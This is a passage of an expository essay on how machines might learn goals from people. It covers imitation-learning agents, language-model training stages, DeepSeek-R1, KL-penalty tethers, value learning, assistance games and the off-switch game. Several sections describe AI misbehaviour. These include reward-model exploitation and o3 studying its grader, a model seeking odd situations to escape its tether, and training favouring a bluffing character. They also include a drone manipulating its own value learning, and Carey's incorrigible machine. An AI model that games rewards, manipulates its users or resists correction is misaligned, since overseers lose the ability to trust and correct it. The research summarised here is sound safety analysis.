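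Learning goals from people seems to require something inborn, because a newborn with no interest in people would have no reason to watch them. Heyes, who rejects the idea that the ability to imitate is inborn, still suggests that human babies may be born with a tendency to stare at faces and an unusual sensitivity to social rewards. But a goal can become independent of the motive that first produced it. A woman who took up the violin to impress her sister may keep playing even after the two stop speaking.

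### Goals nobody demonstrated

People also pursue goals they never saw anyone pursue. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) repeat an example from Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz about Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. No one rewarded him for it, and it is hard to see what inborn drive would lead to that goal.

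To collect more such goals, Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. They translated each of the 98 resulting games by hand into a small program that scores a record of what a player did, so each game is a reward function that a person invented. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

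The inventors' programs are built from small structures, such as a condition that the player is holding some object, and a few of these structures recur often. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and three of those five combine into the simple goal of throwing a ball into a bin. But 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. The inventors seem to have built new goals mostly out of familiar parts, and they probably got many of those parts from games they had seen other people play.

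Davidson and colleagues then built a program to invent games. It scores a candidate game on 89 features, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. It learned the weights by comparing the human games with randomly scrambled versions of them, then searched for varied games with high scores. A hundred people rated a selection without knowing whether a person or the program had invented each game. They rated the program's games about the same as human ones when the two had a similar overall structure. When the structure differed, they found the program's games less human-like, less fun and harder to understand than human ones. Some of these games combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason.

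So a system can choose among many goals by giving each a single score, and it can learn from human examples which kinds of goals should score higher. The experiment shows what kinds of goals people invent in a room full of toys, but not why they find those goals worth pursuing or whether they score goals this way in their heads.

### Agents that learned to follow a person

If imitation can develop from simpler learning, it should be possible to develop it in a machine. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents in a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. An agent gained 1 point for entering a sphere in the correct order and lost 1 for entering the wrong one. The order changed between episodes, and the agent wasn't told what it was. With five spheres there are 24 possible circuits and two are correct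 (the same circuit in either direction), so a random guess is right one time in 12.

During training, a scripted bot that knew the order sometimes walked the circuit and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent received no points for copying it. To measure what the agent learned from the bot, the researchers used this formula:

CT = ½ × (full − solo) / E + ½ × (half − solo) / E

E is the expert's score. "Full", "half" and "solo" are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through, or never appears. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that only follows the expert scores 20 if the expert stays and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the circuit scores 20 in both cases, so its CT is 1.

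In a simple world with four spheres, the agent first wandered aimlessly, then learned to follow the bot, and later to continue after the bot had gone. CT then fell back towards zero while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and walked the circuit more efficiently than the bot. Agents that trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

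The fully trained agents could also follow a human player's route in landscapes they had never seen, and repeat it after the player had left. In a separate test of 1,000 trials with the scripted bot, they followed the demonstrator's direction in every circuit they completed, although the other direction earned the same reward.

Copying helped the agent with a problem it couldn't solve by trial and error alone, which is roughly what Patel said imitation was for. Reward taught the agent to copy and later to do better than its teacher, which seems to fit Sutton's view. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also explains when reward can't teach copying. This happens when the agent can see everything that affects its reward and can learn a separate response to every situation, because the expert then knows nothing useful that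 the agent can't learn by itself.

Both versions describe the skill as learned "purely from individual reward", which slightly overstates the role of reward. During training the agent also had to predict where the expert player was, which trained it to pay attention to the expert. Without this prediction task, the agent ignored the expert and scored nothing. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's attention to infants' attention to other people, so here too something like an inborn interest in others had to come from outside the main reward.

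The agents also followed the bot when it walked a wrong circuit, and they kept repeating the mistake and losing points after the bot had left. They had met only near-perfect experts in training, so they had never needed to learn whether an expert was worth following. The researchers suggest training with a mixture of good and bad experts.

The agents also did not adopt anyone else's goals. They pursued whatever goals they had learned from earning points for spheres, and the human player was useful because she knew the order. If she had been walking in a circle to enjoy the view, they would probably still have followed her, without coming to care about views. One fixed reward can therefore produce an agent that benefits from watching people, but it does so by learning how to reach the designer's goal.

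The agent may not have understood the route. The researchers couldn't tell whether it remembered the order of the spheres or just the path over the ground. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves, which is the same test as moving the bakery. They also tested only one human player, a member of their own team.

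## Language models: human text first, reward afterwards

The agents that learned to follow an expert round coloured spheres had a reward from the start, and watching the expert helped them earn it. Engineers build a language model in the opposite order. They first train a network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use rewards to change what it writes. No other learner has had such a large record of human behaviour to copy, so language models are the best available test of how much a learner can pick up from such a record.

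### Three kinds of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it is given the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Engineers adjust it with the same logarithmic loss used for behavioural cloning. In effect, the writer of the text is the demonstrator, and each token is an action to copy. A network that has had only this first stage is called a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

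A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. After "What is the capital of France?" it might write four more quiz questions, because web pages often list them together. In the second stage, engineers therefore train it on requests paired with good answers, so it still learns by imitation but from better-chosen examples.

Training with rewards usually comes third. When a request has no single right answer, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer against the known one or run the program against a set of tests, so nobody has to judge each attempt.

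Each stage of training has a single numerical measure of success, but that measure changes from one stage to the next.

### Is predicting text a goal?

In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models don't have goals. Patel answered that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because the network's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive. Similarly, someone who guesses each card before a dealer turns it over may become very good at guessing without ever affecting which card comes up.

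Sutton rejected Patel's idea that imitation can serve as a prior, or starting guess, because a prior has to be a guess about something that is true or false. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can take a hint from a person and then check it. Sutton said a language model can't check its hints because nothing in its set-up defines the right thing to say.

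This seems correct as a description of pre-training, which trains the model to predict a web page with a dangerous method of preserving meat just as it does a page with a safe one. It is less convincing as a description of the finished system, because the third stage defines right answers for at least some tasks. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

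His third complaint was that these models can't be surprised. They may be able to predict a user's reply, but if the user replies differently, the network doesn't change. Patel pointed out that a model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and try another approach. But Sutton meant lasting changes, and most deployed networks do stay the same from one conversation to the next.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later replied that the two kinds of learning are continuous with each other. He called imitation "short horizon RL" in which each episode lasts one token. The network predicts a token and gets a reward that depends on the probability it gave the true token.

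The comparison leaves out two differences. The first is the limit Turing noticed on teaching by reward. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while the correct token in pre-training, one of perhaps 100,000, can carry up to about 17 bits. The second, which Sutton raised, is that a guess in pre-training doesn't affect what comes next.

Patel's argument about a starting guess is better, and it doesn't need the two to be continuous. Reward can only strengthen a correct answer that the learner sometimes gives. If a solution takes 100 tokens and a program picks each one at random from 100,000, its chance of writing that solution is 1 in 10^500. A network that has learned from human text may get the problem right one time in twenty, and reward can then strengthen those correct answers. Patel compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating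 it because people will want to drink it cold.

Both sides compare human data to fossil fuel. Patel, borrowing the comparison from the researcher Ilya Sutskever, says that an industrial society had to burn coal before it could build solar panels. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, told *WIRED* that human data had been an amazing shortcut, but that systems which learn for themselves would be the renewable source.

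The Go program AlphaGo learned from human games first, while AlphaZero learned without them and became the better player. Sutton takes this as evidence that human knowledge hinders learning. Patel answers that AlphaGo was already better than any person, so the human games can't have done much harm. The example is probably of little relevance to language, because the rules of Go determine who has won and let a program play against itself millions of times, and no such rules exist for giving advice.

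### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) had set out their alternative a few months before the interview, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They divide rewards into two kinds, either of which a person can supply. An expert's opinion of a cake recipe they have only read is what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, while a report of how the cake tasted after somebody baked it is a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence.

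They think prejudgement limits what a learner can achieve, because the learner can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. In chess, a human judge might mark down a move that gives away a piece for an advantage thirty moves later. A program rewarded for winning the game can learn to make that move.

Their own example of learning from experience also shows how human data can help. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

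The proposal is also less rigid than a single fixed objective. Silver and Sutton admit that an agent pursuing one signal, such as heart rate, wouldn't be much use to people who want many different things. They suggest a network that takes in what the user says and what happens in the world, and outputs the reward. If a user asks for help with her fitness, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. If she says after a month that she is exhausted, the network can give less weight to steps and more to sleep.

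So two of the best-known advocates of learning from reward propose a reward that is a single number, but it changes with what people say, and nobody writes it in full beforehand. They add that one could treat the user's feedback as a fixed overall objective and the changing reward as a means to it. An assistant built that way would have to learn what its user wants, partly from her behaviour.

It could also learn to influence her reports. Silver and Sutton say that people could correct a bad reward step by step, before an agent did serious damage, but that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, is less hopeful. It stresses that both sides are discussing future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning than OpenAI's o3 did.

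### Two companies

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine what people already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how AI can learn to solve problems for itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that by September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and had just added six people it calls cofounders. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, describe a system that will learn everything from its own experience, with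 no pre-training and no imitation.

Sutton took a milder position in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital about his company, Oak Lab. He said there was no reason in principle for prior knowledge and learning to conflict, and that they "should be friends". He complained that researchers who love human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. His co-founder Khurram Javed said that engineers could do as much pre-training as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over models that stop learning once people start to use them.

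They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and its approximation has to suit the part of the world where it finds itself. Nobody can know in advance which part that will be. For example, an assistant can't learn a particular client's preferences before it is switched on.

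Updating a network after every new example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ashby's homeostat had a similar weakness. Oak Lab's first remedy is to give each of the network's internal numbers its own learned learning speed, so that most of the numbers barely change. The second is to keep adding new units with random settings and use training to identify the useful ones. Javed thinks engineers would have to train a new language model from the start to use these methods.

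Human text can still be useful to a learner. Javed even says that agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience. He and Sutton now disagree with Patel mostly about whether today's networks are a suitable base for learning that never stops, an engineering question that a working system could answer.

### Reward without worked examples

DeepSeek's experiments come close to separating what a model gets from examples from what it gets from reward. Guo and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by skipping the second stage and training the base model directly with reward. The model got one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

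For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training procedure compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

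During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers let it answer each problem several times and took the most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

Guo and colleagues suggest that human solutions might have held the model back, because people who write out an answer often leave out checking and false starts. Solomonoff had the same concern when he added a row of carried digits to his sums.

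R1-Zero also had faults that the reward didn't penalise. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek made a more usable model, R1, by alternating between training on examples and training with rewards. The table gives the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero's for comparison.

| Test | R1-Zero (reward only) | First examples | Then reward for reasoning | Then more examples | R1 (then reward for reasoning and helpfulness) |
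|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Quality of open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After a model had trained on the first few thousand examples, rewarding it for reasoning added 15 points in mathematics and almost nothing in following instructions. R1 ended less than 2 points ahead of R1-Zero in mathematics and about 4 points behind it in science, so the extra examples seem to have mattered little for problems that a computer can check. They mattered a lot for following instructions, where R1-Zero scored 25 points lower than a model trained on only the first few thousand examples.

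Open-ended answers improved most in the last stage, which rewarded helpfulness. DeepSeek had trained a network to score helpfulness using 66,000 pairs of answers, after another language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the better answer in each pair. The engineers used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scoring network. That risk is a practical reason why reward has worked best where answers can be checked reliably.

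In 2025 Chu and others compared the two kinds of training more directly, using tasks whose rules they could change. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a target number, and the face cards had different values in training and in the test. Models trained with reward coped better with the new rule, while those trained on examples tended to stick to the old one. But training on examples first still helped, because it taught the model to write answers in a form that the reward could score.

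R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaZero, but R1-Zero began with pre-training on human text, which gave it its starting score of 15.6%. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reward to reinforce. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those too.

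### Does reward add anything new?

Reward might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

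To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times better than the base model at giving a single answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could.

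Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reward did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reward training raised the one-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts steadily fell.

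A model that makes 128 attempts may get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. The researchers also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them.

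Training on another model's solutions, by contrast, did add abilities. A small model trained to copy the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. But DeepSeek-R1 had got some of its skill from reward, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation alone could have produced that skill.

Some researchers dispute the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. A curriculum might work by making correct answers common enough to reward. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so there is almost never a correct answer to reward. If training on easier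 problems first raises its success rate on each step to 50%, it solves the whole problem one time in eight.

Whether the model in this example has gained a new ability or become much more reliable at an old one depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so "the base model could already do it" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. They also left open whether much more reward training would eventually overtake the base model. Their evidence applies to the models and methods of early 2025 and doesn't establish a limit on reward in general.

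### Holding the model close to the imitator

A common way of training with reward has this reliance on the original model built into its mathematics. Engineers often want a model to earn more reward without drifting too far from the text it learned to imitate. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

score = average reward − β × average of log(new probability / original probability)

The second average is a measure of how different the new model is from the original, known as the KL divergence, and β sets how much the difference costs. The model with the highest possible score gives each answer this probability:

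new probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the original model gives the first a much higher probability than the other two.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Original probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
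| New probability, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| New probability, β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

When β is 1, for example, the three products are 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.22, gives the third row.

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the imitator and the less reward changes its answers. The smaller β is better if the third answer really is the best. If that answer only looks good to whoever gives the rewards, the larger β limits the damage, because the model gives it 6% of the time instead of 84%. An answer the imitator would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Real networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but the formula still describes reweighting what the imitator might already have written.

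This tether can be very loose in practice. DeepSeek set its coefficient at 0.001 when training R1-Zero, and every 400 steps it replaced the original model in the formula with the latest version. These replacements weaken the tether further. If training reached the best possible score in each round, four rounds with β at 1 would give the same result as one round with β at 0.25. A tether also doesn't necessarily preserve a model's range. Yue and colleagues trained without one in their main comparison of methods. When they added a weak one, the model did about as well with one attempt but much worse with 128.

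Cohen and others argued in 2024 that the tether can fail for a deeper reason. It ties the model to a prediction of what people would do rather than to what they would actually do. The two are close in familiar situations. But when a situation is unlike anything in the training text, a sensible predictor should be unsure, so it gives some probability to many things that no person would do.

Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance that, in some strange new situation, a person would do X at every step. A model that does X to earn a high reward incurs a total penalty of at most log(100), or about 4.6, times β, even if it does X a thousand times. Once X has happened, it is strong evidence that people do X in this situation, so the predictor assigns a high probability to more of it. The penalty therefore barely grows after the first step, however harmful X may be. A model that is good at earning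 reward would then have an incentive to look for strange situations, because the penalty constrains it less there.

The argument depends on the reward being wrong in those situations, and on the model being capable enough to find and exploit them. The more cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021 avoids the problem because it assigns X the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, so it would hardly ever do X in the strange situation. The drawback is that it needs somebody to ask.

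### Do the models want anything?

Evolution produced animals that learn from reward, some of which also imitate. Patel points out that engineers worked in the opposite direction, starting with a pure imitator and using reward to make it "a coherent agent with goals". It is harder to establish whether a language model has goals of its own than to establish what its training rewarded.

One approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and others offered language models many pairs of outcomes, recorded which one each model chose, and looked for a utility function that fit the choices. They found that utility functions fit the choices of more capable models better, and concluded that these models have something like a system of values.

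Other researchers have found that such stated preferences are unstable, and can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time. If the experimenter always lists "save the forest" before "save the lake", the model appears to care much more about forests. If she uses both orders equally often and averages the results, it appears indifferent. Neither result shows the model's tendency to pick the first option. Averaging is still worthwhile, because any preference that remains after averaging can't come from the order alone.

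Even perfectly stable answers about preferred outcomes would not show whether the model aims at those outcomes when it acts. A model that had learned to imitate one person with consistent tastes would also give consistent answers, and a utility function would fit them. Better evidence would come from a task in which the model could bring about an outcome it had chosen in its answers, but only by getting a lower score.

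In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed an account of why the answers might be both meaningful and unstable. Pre-training text comes from people with very different aims and is full of characters, real and invented. Working out whether the writer of a letter is angry, careful or lying helps to predict its next line, so a base model learns to continue a text as many different characters would. The later training stages make one of them, a helpful assistant, much more likely to appear. On this account, the goals belong to the character, and a change of wording can bring out a somewhat different character.

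The formula for tethered reward roughly shows how training could favor the wrong character. Suppose a base model answers medical questions as a careful expert 60% of the time and as a confident bluffer 40% of the time. Raters like confidence, so they give the expert's answers a reward of 0.5 and the bluffer's a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the bluffer's share rises to 64%, though nobody meant to reward bluffing. The change may spread to legal questions that no rater has scored, because the same character would answer those.

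If the account is right, a language model can acquire goals from people in a way that neither side of the old dispute described. It learns how thousands of kinds of people pursue their aims, and further training then favours some of those kinds over others. It doesn't infer its goals from one person's behaviour, as the machine that watched a woman walk to work tried to do, and no engineer writes them down. But a model can play a considerate person well without knowing what the user wants.

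The account may also become less accurate as engineers train models more with reward. Some versions of o3 studied how a grading program works, which few characters in human writing do. Long training with reward could build habits that belong to no character in the text, and we would then be less able to predict what a model will do from knowing whom it learned to imitate.

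## What value learning must still take as fixed

A designer who wants a machine to learn its goals from people still has to build in two things. The first is a rule for what counts as evidence of a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a rule, any behaviour fits any goal. The second is something that makes the machine pursue the goals it finds. Without it, a machine that has correctly worked out that a woman wants to get to her office quickly could use this to tell her about a shorter route, to sell her a bicycle, or to help a burglar predict when her house will be empty.

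In a language model, both emerge from training and are hard to inspect. Other researchers have tried to write them down, which makes it easier to see what such a learner assumes.

### An agent unsure of its own values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions instead of one. The agent gives each function a probability that depends on its history, meaning everything it has seen and done. It then rates an action like this:

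value of action = Σ over histories h of P(h | action) × [Σ over functions U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

The agent considers each history that could follow the action. It calculates how probable each utility function would be given that history, and scores the history by the average of the functions' values, weighted by those probabilities.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, uses the example of a sandwich-delivery drone to show why the agent has to value outcomes using the probabilities it will have after the action. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that its customer wants cheese and a 40% chance that she wants ham. The right sandwich is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her subtracts 1. Delivering cheese without asking is worth 6, while asking and then delivering what she names is worth 10 − 1 = 9. But if the drone used its present probabilities, it would value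 a ham sandwich at only 4 even after she had asked for ham. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 4.2, which is less than 6, so the drone would never ask.

A drone that judges by future probabilities seems to have an incentive to manipulate them, for instance by editing its memory to show that every customer wants cheese. According to the post, the rule P(U | h) determines which events may change the agent's values, and a sensible rule wouldn't count an edited memory as evidence.

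This works only as well as the rule does. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that a value learner's present values can give it a motive to manipulate its own learning. Suppose the ham shop is far away, so that even a correct ham sandwich is worth only 7. A neutral question is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, ignoring the cost of asking. Suppose also that 95% of customers say yes to "You want cheese, don't you?" If the drone takes every answer at face value, it values the leading question at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85, so it asks the leading question. A better rule would account for how the drone phrased the question. Even if every cheese-lover says yes, a yes should raise the probability of cheese only to 0.6 / 0.95, or about 63%.

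Dewey's agent builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and describes another choice the designer has to make. Some hypotheses predict events only up to a certain point, so the designer must decide how the agent values what comes after. Some researchers treat the missing predictions as a chance that the agent dies.

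### A reward that only one player knows

Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, has since argued for machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, which start out unsure what those are, and which learn about them from what people do. The mathematical version is the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the score that a person and a machine try to maximise together as

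J = average of Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, person's action, machine's action; θ)

Here s is the situation at step t, γ is the discount factor, and θ is the person's goal. Both players receive the same reward R, but only the person knows θ. If θ includes a liking for bakeries, the machine helps the woman get to one but doesn't adopt the goal of visiting bakeries itself. *Superintelligence 21* compares such a machine to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. He acts on his best guess and keeps trying to find out more.

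The machine also needs a model of how people act on their goals, and a slightly wrong one can make it impossible to correct. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point the next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go either at the side or on top for shape B. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 25%, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons that she was certain to do this under A and had an even chance of doing it under B. The probability of A becomes

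(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it builds B. A block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B, so she has no move that stops the robot from building it. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

To solve this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat her move as a message. If she had wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so putting it at the side suggests she wants A. They proved that in one class of games, a robot that reasons this way learns the goal in a single step, whatever it believed beforehand.

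*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies games that a person and an assistant play over many rounds. The person sees a fact about the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the person's actions. The paper's algorithms guarantee that the pair's average score approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned.

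Critics say that value learning moves the problem up a level. Designers no longer have to write down the woman's preferences, but they must write the rules for finding them and get those right the first time. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, makes this argument and reports an exchange about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell asked whether writing a correct algorithm for square roots would "just" move the problem of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that nobody knows a rule that works.

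Russell's comparison is fair, except that anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and there is no similar check for a list of what a woman wants. People who insist on a fixed objective are right that this learner starts with something it didn't learn. But it starts with a way of finding out about goals, which a designer can write without knowing whether the woman likes bakeries.

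### When to let a person decide

A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small game to work out when that reason is strong enough. A robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person, who then allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10.

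| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an informed person decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does best to let her decide, because she stops the plan only when it is bad. But she may make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring to her is worth

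0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

When she errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting without asking. If she errs more often, the robot does better by acting alone. The threshold is 30% because the robot's best guess is wrong 30% of the time. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would ignore anyone who erred more than 1% of the time.

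Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the robot's other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. But deferring is only better if the person's decision depends on how good the plan is. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, deferring would never beat the better of the other two choices. The researchers also describe a machine that shouldn't defer, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

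In their model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If a person errs 30% of the time when 10 points are at stake, their formula puts her error rate at about 0.02% when 100 points are at stake, and the robot should certainly ask her. If she erred 30% of the time whatever the stakes, raising them would not change whether the robot should ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of error, including a flat rate.

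The calculation also assumes that she understands the plan. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of 210 people, using a task in which a person tells an AI where to put puzzle pieces. Participants who got only the AI's standard message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and were no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. If the woman approved 78% of the robot's plans, good or bad, deferring to her would be worth 0.78 × 4, or about 3.1, which is less than acting alone.

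Precise descriptions of the move, and especially well-aimed expressions of doubt, cut the acceptance of wrong moves to 36% and mostly preserved the acceptance of right ones. If she approved 78% of good plans and 36% of bad ones, deferring would be worth about 4.4, which narrowly favors asking her. But doubts derived from the model's own measured uncertainty could do more harm than good. Solving a puzzle is very different from deciding whether to switch off a powerful system, but the result suggests that whether deferring makes sense depends partly on how well the machine explains itself.

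Making the robot as unsure as possible wouldn't help, because it would then have little idea which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for the case where a person first tells the robot about her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the robot also has to allow for options that a person can't compare.

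### When the model contains an error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the person can recommend an action. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine's formula values the risky action at 2 or 54. The machine doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong.

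The faulty formula ranks the risky action above the safe one whatever she wants, so telling the machine what she wants cannot change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would do better not to use the machine.

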